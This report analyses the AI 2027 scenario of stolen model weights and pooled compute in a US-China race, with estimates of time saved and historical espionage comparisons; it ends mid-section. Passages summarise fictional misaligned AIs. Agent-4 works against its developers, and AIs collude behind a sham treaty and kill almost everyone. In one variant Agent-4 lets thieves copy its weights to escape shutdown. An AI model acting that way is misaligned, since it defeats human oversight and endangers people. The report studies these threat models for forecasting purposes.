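# Stolen model weights and nationalised compute in a US-China AI arms race

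## The scenario of a stolen model and pooled compute

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and companies do most of the work in both countries. Governments could change the pace of that competition in two ways. A state's intelligence services could steal a copy of a leading model from a company in the other country, or a government could take control of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in a month-by-month scenario and made the idea widely known. The scenario is fiction, but many of its numbers can be checked.

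### Weights, secrets and compute

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further. The file is cheap to copy but expensive to produce. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the leading company in the scenario builds data centres for a training run of 10²⁸ operations. A state that steals a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, skips the training run and much of the research that led up to it.

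Algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, are a separate target for theft. They include training techniques, design choices and knowledge of what fails. Employees can pass on many of them in conversation, so they are easier to steal than weights and the theft is harder to notice. They are useful mainly to a country with a serious AI project of its own, so in *AI 2027* Russian spies routinely collect them but gain little.

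A rival can also narrow the gap without stealing weights. It can download the open-weight models that some developers release, or it can practise distillation, training its own model on the answers of another. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Scott Alexander, 2025), a commentary by one of the scenario's five authors, puts the best open models a year or two behind the leading companies' own and assumes that this gap will persist. If so, stealing a leading company's weights would give a rival a more advanced model than any it could download.

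Unlike weights and secrets, compute can't be copied. A state that wants more must buy chips, make them, smuggle them or take them from someone else. Chips also limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run at once and how many experiments those copies can carry out. This makes pooling attractive, since a country may own a great deal of compute and still have no single project that can use most of it.

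The scenario connects these resources through the research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI assistance than without it. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half, including the time that experiments take to run. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from growing compute, which AI assistance does not speed up in the short run. Overall progress therefore goes at roughly (*m* + 1)/2 times its ordinary speed, where *m* is the multiplier. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to five.

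A multiplier speeds up progress without changing the limits of a technology. Suppose unaided researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year and would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days and the improvements run out after 18 to 37 days.

Much of a stolen model's value to a thief lies in this multiplier. In the scenario, the leading American model gives its owner a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and China could raise its own research speed by nearly 50% if it stole that model.

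### China falls behind and pools its resources

The scenario uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American company, three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. OpenBrain names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and trains them mainly to speed up AI research.

In *AI 2027*, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026. A note puts this at 3 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), which implies a world total of about 25 million. China's stock has doubled in a year. Of the 1.5 million added, 800,000 come from Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia hardware and 250,000 from legal imports. China's domestic chips are three years behind the best that Taiwan makes for American companies, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind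 OpenBrain's.

At this point the Chinese leader, who has so far distrusted software companies, commits the state to the race and begins to nationalise AI research. Nationalisation can mean that the state owns companies or compute, or that it directs their use by compulsion; here it is closer to the second. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they share weights and divide jobs among one another's data centres, and the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute. Over 80% of new chips go to a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

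In the scenario, neither share is higher because much of the existing compute runs services such as recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters, and companies had already ordered many of the new chips for other purposes. Even so, the zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of 2026 and comes close to 100% by summer 2027.

Pooling compute does not solve DeepCent's problem, because OpenBrain has better models, which are speeding up its research. Chinese intelligence therefore prepares to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its planners believe they may get only one chance, since OpenBrain will notice a theft and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, which may by then be too well protected to steal. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels, and OpenBrain has meanwhile reached the third, which is meant to stop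 criminal groups and disgruntled employees but is not enough to stop a determined state.

### The theft and its aftermath

In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, up from a doubling with the latest version of Agent-1. The company shows the model to the US government. A cabinet member raises nationalisation, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. He instead adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

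In February, China steals Agent-2's weights in a fast operation that combines hacking with an insider's access. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic, so the Americans learn of the theft almost at once, but too late to stop it.

Washington places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes most of the high-capacity connections out of its data centres. AI 2027 estimates that by the time of the next model, a thief using the same approach would need more than three months to get the file out. The president also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. These do little immediate damage because China has by now put 40% of its AI compute in the zone and cut it off from outside networks. The pooling that China began for speed therefore also protects the stolen model from retaliation. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

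DeepCent then has to put Agent-2 to use with about half of OpenBrain's compute, spread over a larger number of weaker chips of several types that do not work together easily. In the scenario, Agent-2 itself works on this engineering problem, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

By August the stolen model has brought China close to the frontier, but DeepCent is still two months behind and works at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. Its AIs give it a multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. The formula above converts these multipliers to overall speeds of 5.5 and 13, a ratio of about 0.42, which is roughly consistent with the scenario's figure of half.

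China's two-month lag in the summer of 2027 represents at least twice as much research as its six-month lag in mid-2026. In mid-2026 China was six months behind a company with a multiplier of about 1.5, which amounts to about nine months of unaided algorithmic research. In the summer of 2027 it is two months behind a company whose multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 since June, which amounts to between 20 and 50 months. Chinese officials in the scenario worry about this widening gap because small differences in AI now could become critical differences in military power soon afterwards.

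Not all of China's gain in calendar time can be credited to the theft. Between mid-2026 and August 2027, China also merges its research teams, nearly triples its compute, and receives a steady supply of algorithmic secrets. Its last spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being caught by American investigators. The scenario has no version without the theft, so it gives no estimate of how much time the theft alone saved.

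### The American plan to pool compute

With the lead down to two months, the White House draws up contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise and direct private production for national defence, to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%. American companies together hold 70%, but the other 20% is in small clusters, supports critical services, or would be too hard to secure.

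The plan would raise a two-to-one compute advantage over China, which has 10% of the world total, to five to one. The ratio in the scenario may be higher, because the main text gives DeepCent almost all of China's compute, but the figures in the notes add up to 75% of it, or about 7.5% of the world total.

The plan would probably not be easy, according to a note in the scenario. If the heads of the trailing companies resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", though the government might win them over with a place in the project. The Pentagon also prepares a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Some officials in Beijing propose a second theft, and others propose action against Taiwan, where one manufacturer makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China is interested in an arms control treaty and approaches American diplomats, without result.

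### What becomes of the plan

The story divides in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers have found evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it is working against them. The theft matters a great deal to this decision because the strongest argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

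In the first ending, the committee carries on, and the DPA plan never comes up again. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months anyway, because Agent-4 builds a more capable successor. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the president refuses them. Both countries hand their military build-up to their AIs. The AIs make a deal with each other behind a sham treaty, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone.

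In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and in November 2027 the government uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of compute from 20% to 50%, as planned. *AI 2027* calls this a soft nationalisation. It works because the companies' leaders agree to it beforehand. They accept token payments, bring no lawsuits, and join the new governing structure along with much of their staff.

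In the branch where OpenBrain chooses to be careful, the government pools compute to make up for the resulting slowdown. The company replaces Agent-4, which has a multiplier of 70, with a safer model that reaches 20, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The fivefold advantage in compute then slowly restores the lead, and in February 2028 the multipliers are 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent. American cyberattacks also help, slowing China's progress by 25% and later by 40%. In July 2028 the two countries sign a treaty that their AIs have negotiated on terms that favour the American side, and people remain in control.

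The two endings support seizing compute less strongly than the headline numbers suggest. The United States extends its lead without pooling compute in one ending, and in the other it needs pooling only to regain the advantage it deliberately gave up.

### What kind of evidence a scenario is

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Its authors wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. They also used comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and AI research. Supplements on compute, timelines, security and other subjects support the main estimates.

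An exercise of this kind can reveal moves that a single author would overlook and show what informed people do when they play a leader who is losing. The organisers decide in the rules whether a theft succeeds and whether a court upholds a seizure, so the exercise cannot establish that either would happen.

AI 2027 is less confident about events from 2027 on, including the theft and the DPA plan. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI-driven research dominates the story, and its authors thought events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than described. They also considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system that matches people across intellectual work, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

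They have since checked their predictions twice. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Company revenue had grown slightly faster than they expected, while scores on a well-known programming test had risen more slowly. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for the full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The AI Futures Project, their research group, made the latest revision in August 2026, raising its estimate of the real pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

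| In the scenario | In the authors' 2026 assessments |
|---|---|
| The leading US company is 3–9 months ahead of its US rivals | 0–2 months ahead (February) |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 7 months behind (August) |
| China holds about 12% of world AI compute | Still a reasonable estimate, on thin data (August) |
| China starts to merge its AI research in mid-2026 | Apparently has not happened (August) |
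| The leading US company has reached security level 3 | Not deserved, though weights alone may be better protected (August) |

China's distance from the frontier and its share of compute are close to what the authors predicted, so China has the motive they gave it for stealing a model. As far as they can tell, the Chinese leadership has not made the decision they predicted, though they add that they are not experts on China. Trends in chips and test scores are easier to extrapolate than the choices of a few leaders, and the steps that matter most here, orders to steal a model or seize compute, depend on those choices.

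The scenario places the theft 22 months after its publication. If progress continues at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, a model like Agent-2 would arrive between the spring and late autumn of 2027. This estimate only stretches the scenario's timeline, and it assumes that everything slows by the same factor.

A more serious difficulty is that the value of a stolen model depends largely on the research multiplier, which nobody observes directly. In the scenario it is about 1.9 by the end of 2026. In August the AI Futures Project reported Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes programmers at leading companies about twice as fast. The evidence behind that estimate ranged from a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study by METR, which measures AI capabilities, to an average of 4 in an internal survey at Anthropic. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected to benefit from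 AI were less willing to take part. The Anthropic survey relied on employees' assessments of themselves. Even a reliable figure for coding would overstate the multiplier. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that doubling the speed of coding falls well short of doubling the speed of research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for compute.

The authors did not intend the scenario as advice. They gave their advice in a 2026 successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication. *Plan A* describes the United States and China opening their AI research to each other to an unusual degree, so that neither feels compelled to race.

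### Several companies, or one government project

The original scenario's assumption that a single American company would be far ahead has held up poorly. Such a lead makes it clear what China should steal and who should receive the pooled compute. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, objected that other large American companies would remain significant and that their political influence would complicate any attempt at nationalisation. The February 2026 grading found the leading companies at most two months apart, which supports the first part of this objection.

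Veld (2026), in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, worked out a variant with help from the original authors. OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only a month, and China is more than six months behind. China steals Agent-2 as before. Some months later it steals Agent-4 too, and this time nobody notices. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work and lets the thieves through because it expects OpenBrain to shut it down and wants somewhere else to run. When the US government orders the shutdown, China takes the lead for the first time.

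The president then uses the DPA to move compute in the opposite direction. Because tests have cast doubt on OpenBrain's models, he sells most of its compute to a competitor, Elaris Labs, which has already absorbed the third company. This differs from the original in two ways. The second theft matters far more than the first because it puts the thief in the lead, and the government has to choose a winner among companies of similar strength, based on whose model it judges to be safe. Veld also changed other assumptions, including how Agent-4 behaves under threat, so the variant does not isolate the effect of closer competition.

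The idea that Washington would step in is older than *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 officials would consider a government-led AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and would decide to go ahead. This goes further than *AI 2027*, where the leading company stays in business and the state moves other companies' compute to it. Alexander expected AI companies to remain private but be treated as a security matter, as uranium miners are, rather than be fully nationalised.

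*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard (2026)* rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The closer open-weight models stay to the frontier, the less a state gains by stealing a closed one.

### The links in the chain

*AI 2027* describes a sequence of steps, and the full sequence is less likely than any single step. If six independent steps each had a 70% chance, all six would occur about 12% of the time. The steps in this scenario are not independent, and some would matter even if others never occurred. For example, either a theft or pooled compute could speed up China's research without the other. It therefore makes more sense to assess the steps one by one than to accept or reject the whole scenario.

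1. **The theft succeeds.** A state gets a file of several terabytes out of a company that is trying to protect it. Breaches at AI companies and the strength of their defences bear on this.
2. **The stolen model saves time.** In the scenario China's lag falls from six months to two, with other causes at work. The saving depends on the multiplier, on the thief's compute, and on how soon the stolen model becomes obsolete.
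3. **A government pools compute.** China does so by decree, and the United States through the DPA with the companies' consent. Law, politics and what both governments have done so far are the evidence.
4. **Pooling helps.** A company that goes from 20% to 50% of world compute has two and a half times as much. How much faster its research then goes is a separate question, and the scenario's own figures suggest a modest answer.
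5. **Armed forces benefit.** Both governments in the story assume that a lead of months in AI becomes a military advantage. That requires weapons, software and organisations that can absorb the better models in time.
6. **The rival responds.** The theft brings sabotage and tighter security, and the shrinking American lead brings plans for seizure and for air strikes. Whether real governments would answer in kind, or would negotiate, determines whether either act leaves its author ahead for long.

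## How much time a stolen model saves

A state that steals a frontier model can use it as soon as it has suitable software and chips. It can use the model to write code, search for flaws in other people's software, sift intelligence or do AI research. It can also retrain the model on its own data, remove the safeguards, or use the output to train a model of its own. The company that built the model cannot cut off this access or see how the state uses it.

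Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the means to build the next model. Weights hold no readable record of which data the company used, which practice tasks it bought or wrote, or which experiments failed. Some of that is in code and documents that a thief could also take, but much of it is known only to the staff. In *AI 2027*, AIs write nearly all the code at OpenBrain by June 2027, yet research would still slow by half if the human researchers left. Stolen weights also lack any later training. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously and updates its weights every day, so the thieves get a single day's version.

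Hardware is another obstacle. Engineers tune a large model's software to particular chips, including the precision of the arithmetic and the way data moves between machines. On other chips the model may run slowly, or not at all, until somebody rewrites that software. A capable model can help with the rewriting, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips, which research needs mainly for experiments. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. A thief with a quarter of OpenBrain's compute could still run tens of thousands of AI researchers, but they would be waiting for experimental results much of the time.

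*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on whether companies should release model weights, separates the date on which someone obtains the weights from the date on which they can use them effectively. If effective use requires several things, the second date depends on whichever arrives last. A thief that has the weights on the first day and engineers within a week, but no suitable chips for four months, cannot start until the chips arrive.

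Commey also treats theft as one route among several, alongside independent development, distillation, leaks and the release of a comparable model by someone else. The actor gets its model by whichever route succeeds first. Suppose an espionage campaign alone would take six months on average to give China an adequate model, and the other routes together would take the same time. If each route has a constant chance of success from day to day, and the routes are independent, the expected wait with both is three months. The campaign therefore saves three of the six months China would otherwise expect to wait.

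### How soon the lead returns

This report's own simple calculation, which leaves out a great deal, estimates how long the thief would stay close to the leader. As before, a research multiplier *m* gives a total speed of (1 + *m*)/2, measured in months of ordinary progress per calendar month. Ordinary progress is progress at the pace of unaided researchers. The leader's speed is *v*L, the thief's is *v*F, and the leader is *G* months of ordinary progress ahead before the theft.

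On the day of the theft the thief draws level. The lead then grows by *v*L − *v*F every month, and it is back to its old size after

*T* = *G* / (*v*L − *v*F)

calendar months. With *G* = 6, a leader at speed 2 and a thief at speed 1, the lead returns in six months. With the multipliers that *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, 25 for the leader and 10 for the thief, the speeds are 13 and 5.5 and the lead returns in about 0.8 months, or 24 days.

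| Leader's speed | Thief's speed | Time until a lead of six months of ordinary progress returns | Calendar time by which the thief then trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 13 | 5.5 | 24 days | 14 days |
| 13 | 13 | Never | None |

The calculation assumes that the thief can use the model at once, that both speeds stay constant, that the leader does not slow down to improve its security, and that progress runs along a single scale. The thief's speed already accounts for the help it gets from the stolen model and the limits of its own compute.

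The least realistic of these assumptions is that the thief can use the model immediately. Suppose the thief needs a month to get it running, and none of its own research in that month carries over. At speeds of 2 and 1, the lead returns five months after the theft instead of six. At speeds of 13 and 5.5, the delay makes the theft nearly worthless. The leader makes 13 months of ordinary progress in that month, so its lead is more than twice its old size by the time the thief can use the model. In the same month, the thief's own researchers would have covered 5.5 of the six months that separated them from the stolen model.

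The share of progress that comes from algorithms matters less. If it were three quarters instead of half, multipliers of 25 and 10 would give speeds of 19 and 7.75, and the lead would return in 16 days instead of 24.

The theft moves the thief forward permanently, even if the leader regains its lead. In the slower example, the thief works at speed 1 with or without the stolen model and would have needed six months to build an equivalent. Six months after the theft, it is six months of ordinary progress behind the leader, instead of the twelve it would have been without the theft. However, the leader will still pull away again unless the theft also raises the thief's speed to the leader's.

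The last column of the table matters because a lead can be measured in ordinary progress or in calendar time. At speed 13, the leader makes six months of ordinary progress in only two weeks, so the lead it regains so quickly is very short in calendar time. In both the slow and the fast example, the thief falls behind by roughly half a calendar month for every month that passes. The right measure depends on what the lead is for. Ordinary progress is the better unit when a given difference in capability decides a contest, such as a cyberattack against a defended network. But a two-week lead is worth very little to an army that has to buy equipment and train people before it can use a model.

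### Equal compute and repeated thefts

If the thief has as much compute as the leader, the leader never regains its lead. With the same model and chips and equally good staff, both work at the same speed, so the denominator of the formula is zero. A thief with more compute would overtake the leader. Stolen models and compute therefore make each other more valuable. A stolen model is worth most to a state that already has the chips, and much less to one that still needs them.

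Repeated theft has a similar effect, because the lead can grow only until the next theft. If the leader's speed is 2 and the thief's is 1, a thief that steals the newest model every three months is never more than three months of ordinary progress behind, and is one and a half months behind on average. At speeds of 13 and 5.5, the lead grows to 22.5 months between quarterly thefts. To keep the lead from exceeding six months, the thief would have to steal a new model every 24 days, each time from a company that had just been robbed.

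In *AI 2027*, China steals weights only once, although its spies take algorithmic secrets for years. In an online discussion after publication, one reader thought it naive to suppose that a determined state with people inside the company would manage only one or two thefts. A contributor to the scenario replied that a second theft had been a toss-up. The scenario left it out because the company and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind by then, so it had less to gain.

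China had more to gain from a second theft than from the first, because the two-month lag of summer 2027 represents more research than the six-month lag of mid-2026, though the second stolen model would also have become outdated faster. The argument that China had less to gain from a second theft is based on calendar time, which understates the gain.

The argument for upload limits depends on the size of the stolen file. A reviewer of the scenario's draft first found that argument persuasive, but later became less confident in it because companies were training smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and thieves might be able to compress what they took. The reviewer's best guess was that China would have stolen the later stages of training again, and probably a full set of weights too. Even so, the scenario has only three main models before December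 2027, when OpenBrain's security becomes very good, and an operation that takes months can happen only a few times before then.

### The gap in late 2026

How much time a theft would save today depends first on how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Most estimates put the gap at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. In August, the AI Futures Project also estimated the gap at about seven months.

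The US government's figure is slightly higher. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model was roughly level with American ones on the tests DeepSeek had selected for its own technical report, but behind on others from the suite CAISI had committed to in advance. A developer naturally reports the tests on which its model does well, so the second result deserves more weight, though CAISI is an agency of one of the competing governments.

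Researchers have compared models most closely on hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on short exercises and long simulated attacks. The gap has roughly held since. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as good on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The lag was therefore four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights.

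A lag of a few months can conceal a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on tests of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. For a state that wants a cyber weapon, that difference may justify a theft that a gap of "about six months" would not.

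Reports that give the gap as a percentage are harder to use because a percentage can't be turned into months. Differences in scores shrink when models approach the top of a test, even if the stronger models are pulling ahead on harder work. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% by October.

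At the low end of the other estimates in months, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). At the high end, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

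All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A thief inside a company would take the best model there, released or not. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company keeps a model for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a public gap of eight months is an actual gap of twelve. Keeping dangerous models inside the company therefore raises the value of stealing one. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the actual gap smaller, but there is less public evidence about this.

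The gap also depends on how much Chinese companies already take from American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments, espionage and help from American models in research. The division is meant to help answer whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which a count of months does not. It also matters for a theft, because some of what a stolen model offers would replace help that China already gets by other means. Adding the model's full value to China's present speed would count that help twice.

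### How fast research goes now

The speeds in the formula are much less certain than the gap. Until late 2026 most of the evidence concerned programming, which is only part of research. The most striking figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would raise research output by less. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic production function (the Cobb–Douglas) gives 8 to the power of ½, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Waiting for compute to run experiments reduces the gain further.

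A direct measurement arrived in November, after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based on an index of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

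The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are treated, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the finding depends on the unreleased models, since a reader looking only at public models could see one jump in the spring and otherwise a steady pace. Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is some evidence that algorithmic secrets are worth stealing.

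METR's figure is for total progress, so it can go into the formula as a speed. It also allows a rough estimate of the research multiplier. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which puts the speed due to AI at 1.8. If AI affects only the algorithmic half of progress, the multiplier is 2 × 1.8 − 1, or 2.6. That is close to the 3 that *AI 2027* gives for Agent-2 in January 2027, and it fits Mowshowitz's view that events are several months ahead of the scenario. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same steps give a multiplier of only 1.6, which would put events behind the scenario.

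These figures allow a rough estimate for a theft in late 2026. A calendar lag of eight months behind a company at speed 2 is 16 months of ordinary progress. If the thief then worked at speed 1, the old lag would take 16 months to return, and at speed 1.5 it would take 32. The result depends as much on where the leader's speed falls in METR's range. With the thief at speed 1, the lag would take about 35 months to return behind a leader at 1.3, and 12 months behind a leader at 3. These times are far longer than the 24 days in the fast example because the calendar lag is much longer. An eight-month lag can't return in less than eight months, which is how long it would take if the thief made no progress at all.

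On today's figures, a stolen model would keep its thief closer to the frontier for a year or more, provided the thief could run it promptly, but would speed up the thief's own research only modestly. This would change if AI research continued to accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A model stolen during such an acceleration would be a much stronger research tool, and any delay in using it would set the thief back much further.

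### What earlier spying gained

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model and used it to catch up, so evidence on how much time such a theft saves has to come from other technologies. The most famous case is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the Soviet Union had saved at least 18 months. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of about two to three years.

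Besides a design, the Soviet bomb project needed to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and these tasks largely determined how long it took. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly thought that this alone had saved a year. The more uranium the project had, the more useful the stolen design was, much as the usefulness of stolen model weights now depends on compute. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists, who checked the stolen information and could have designed a bomb without it.

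However, a bomb design holds its value better than an AI model. The 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, whatever the Americans had developed since. Some uses of a stolen model also hold their value. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so until the hospital improves its defences. But a model used for research loses its value to a competitor as soon as better ones are available.

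In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured the returns to spying across a whole economy. They used the East German foreign intelligence service's records of information supplied by its informants from 1970 to 1989. They matched this information to industrial sectors and compared it with the gap between West and East Germany in each sector's total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital). Sectors that received more information later closed more of the gap. They estimated that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the espionage.

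That gain is real but small for two decades of work by one of the most successful intelligence services of the period, and East German industry remained far behind. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and returns were highest in sectors already close to the West German frontier. Both findings suggest that China would gain more from a model than East Germany did from its average stolen document, because the weights of a frontier model are a single item of very high quality and Chinese AI companies are only months behind. The comparison is limited because productivity in a planned economy is hard to measure and the spies may have concentrated on sectors the state already favoured. Glitz and Meyersson tested many alternative explanations but could not assign the stolen information at random.

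Military technology gives the strongest reason for doubt. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that stealing their designs no longer lets a rival copy them quickly. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. A modern fighter aircraft depends on thousands of parts that must work together at extreme temperatures and tolerances. Much of the knowledge needed to build one comes from the experience of large organisations and isn't recorded in blueprints. The paper's main modern case is China's J-20, which it compares with the American F-22. Even with extensive espionage, China struggled for years to build a comparable aircraft, particularly its engines.

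Most of this argument does not apply to model weights. Someone who steals an aircraft's plans still has to manufacture the aircraft, but stolen weights are the finished product, and every copy is identical to the original. The argument applies more strongly to the next model. Training one is a large engineering project in which many parts have to work together, and staff seldom write down what they learn from failures. A thief without that experience could have the best model in the world and still be slow to improve on it.

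None of the historical cases is a good guide to how much a stolen model could help the thief use it. Those who stole an engine still had to work out its metallurgy, and those who stole bomb plans still had to train physicists. A capable model can read the thief's code, adapt itself to unfamiliar chips and suggest how its developers probably trained it. If models become good enough at this, they will supply some of the organisational knowledge that Gilli and Gilli thought thieves could not steal.

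## How model weights are protected

A company that runs a frontier model can't simply lock its weights away, because the chips that compute answers for customers must have a copy in memory. A company with millions of users therefore keeps copies on many servers, often in several data centres. Researchers also need the weights to train the model further, test it and study how it works. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to decrypt them before using them.

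Many employees at AI companies have access to model weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumed that around 1,000 people at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Popular tools for debugging a model or examining its inner workings often give the user the whole weights file. A company can replace them with tools that return only results, but its researchers then have less freedom to experiment.

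### Attackers and security levels

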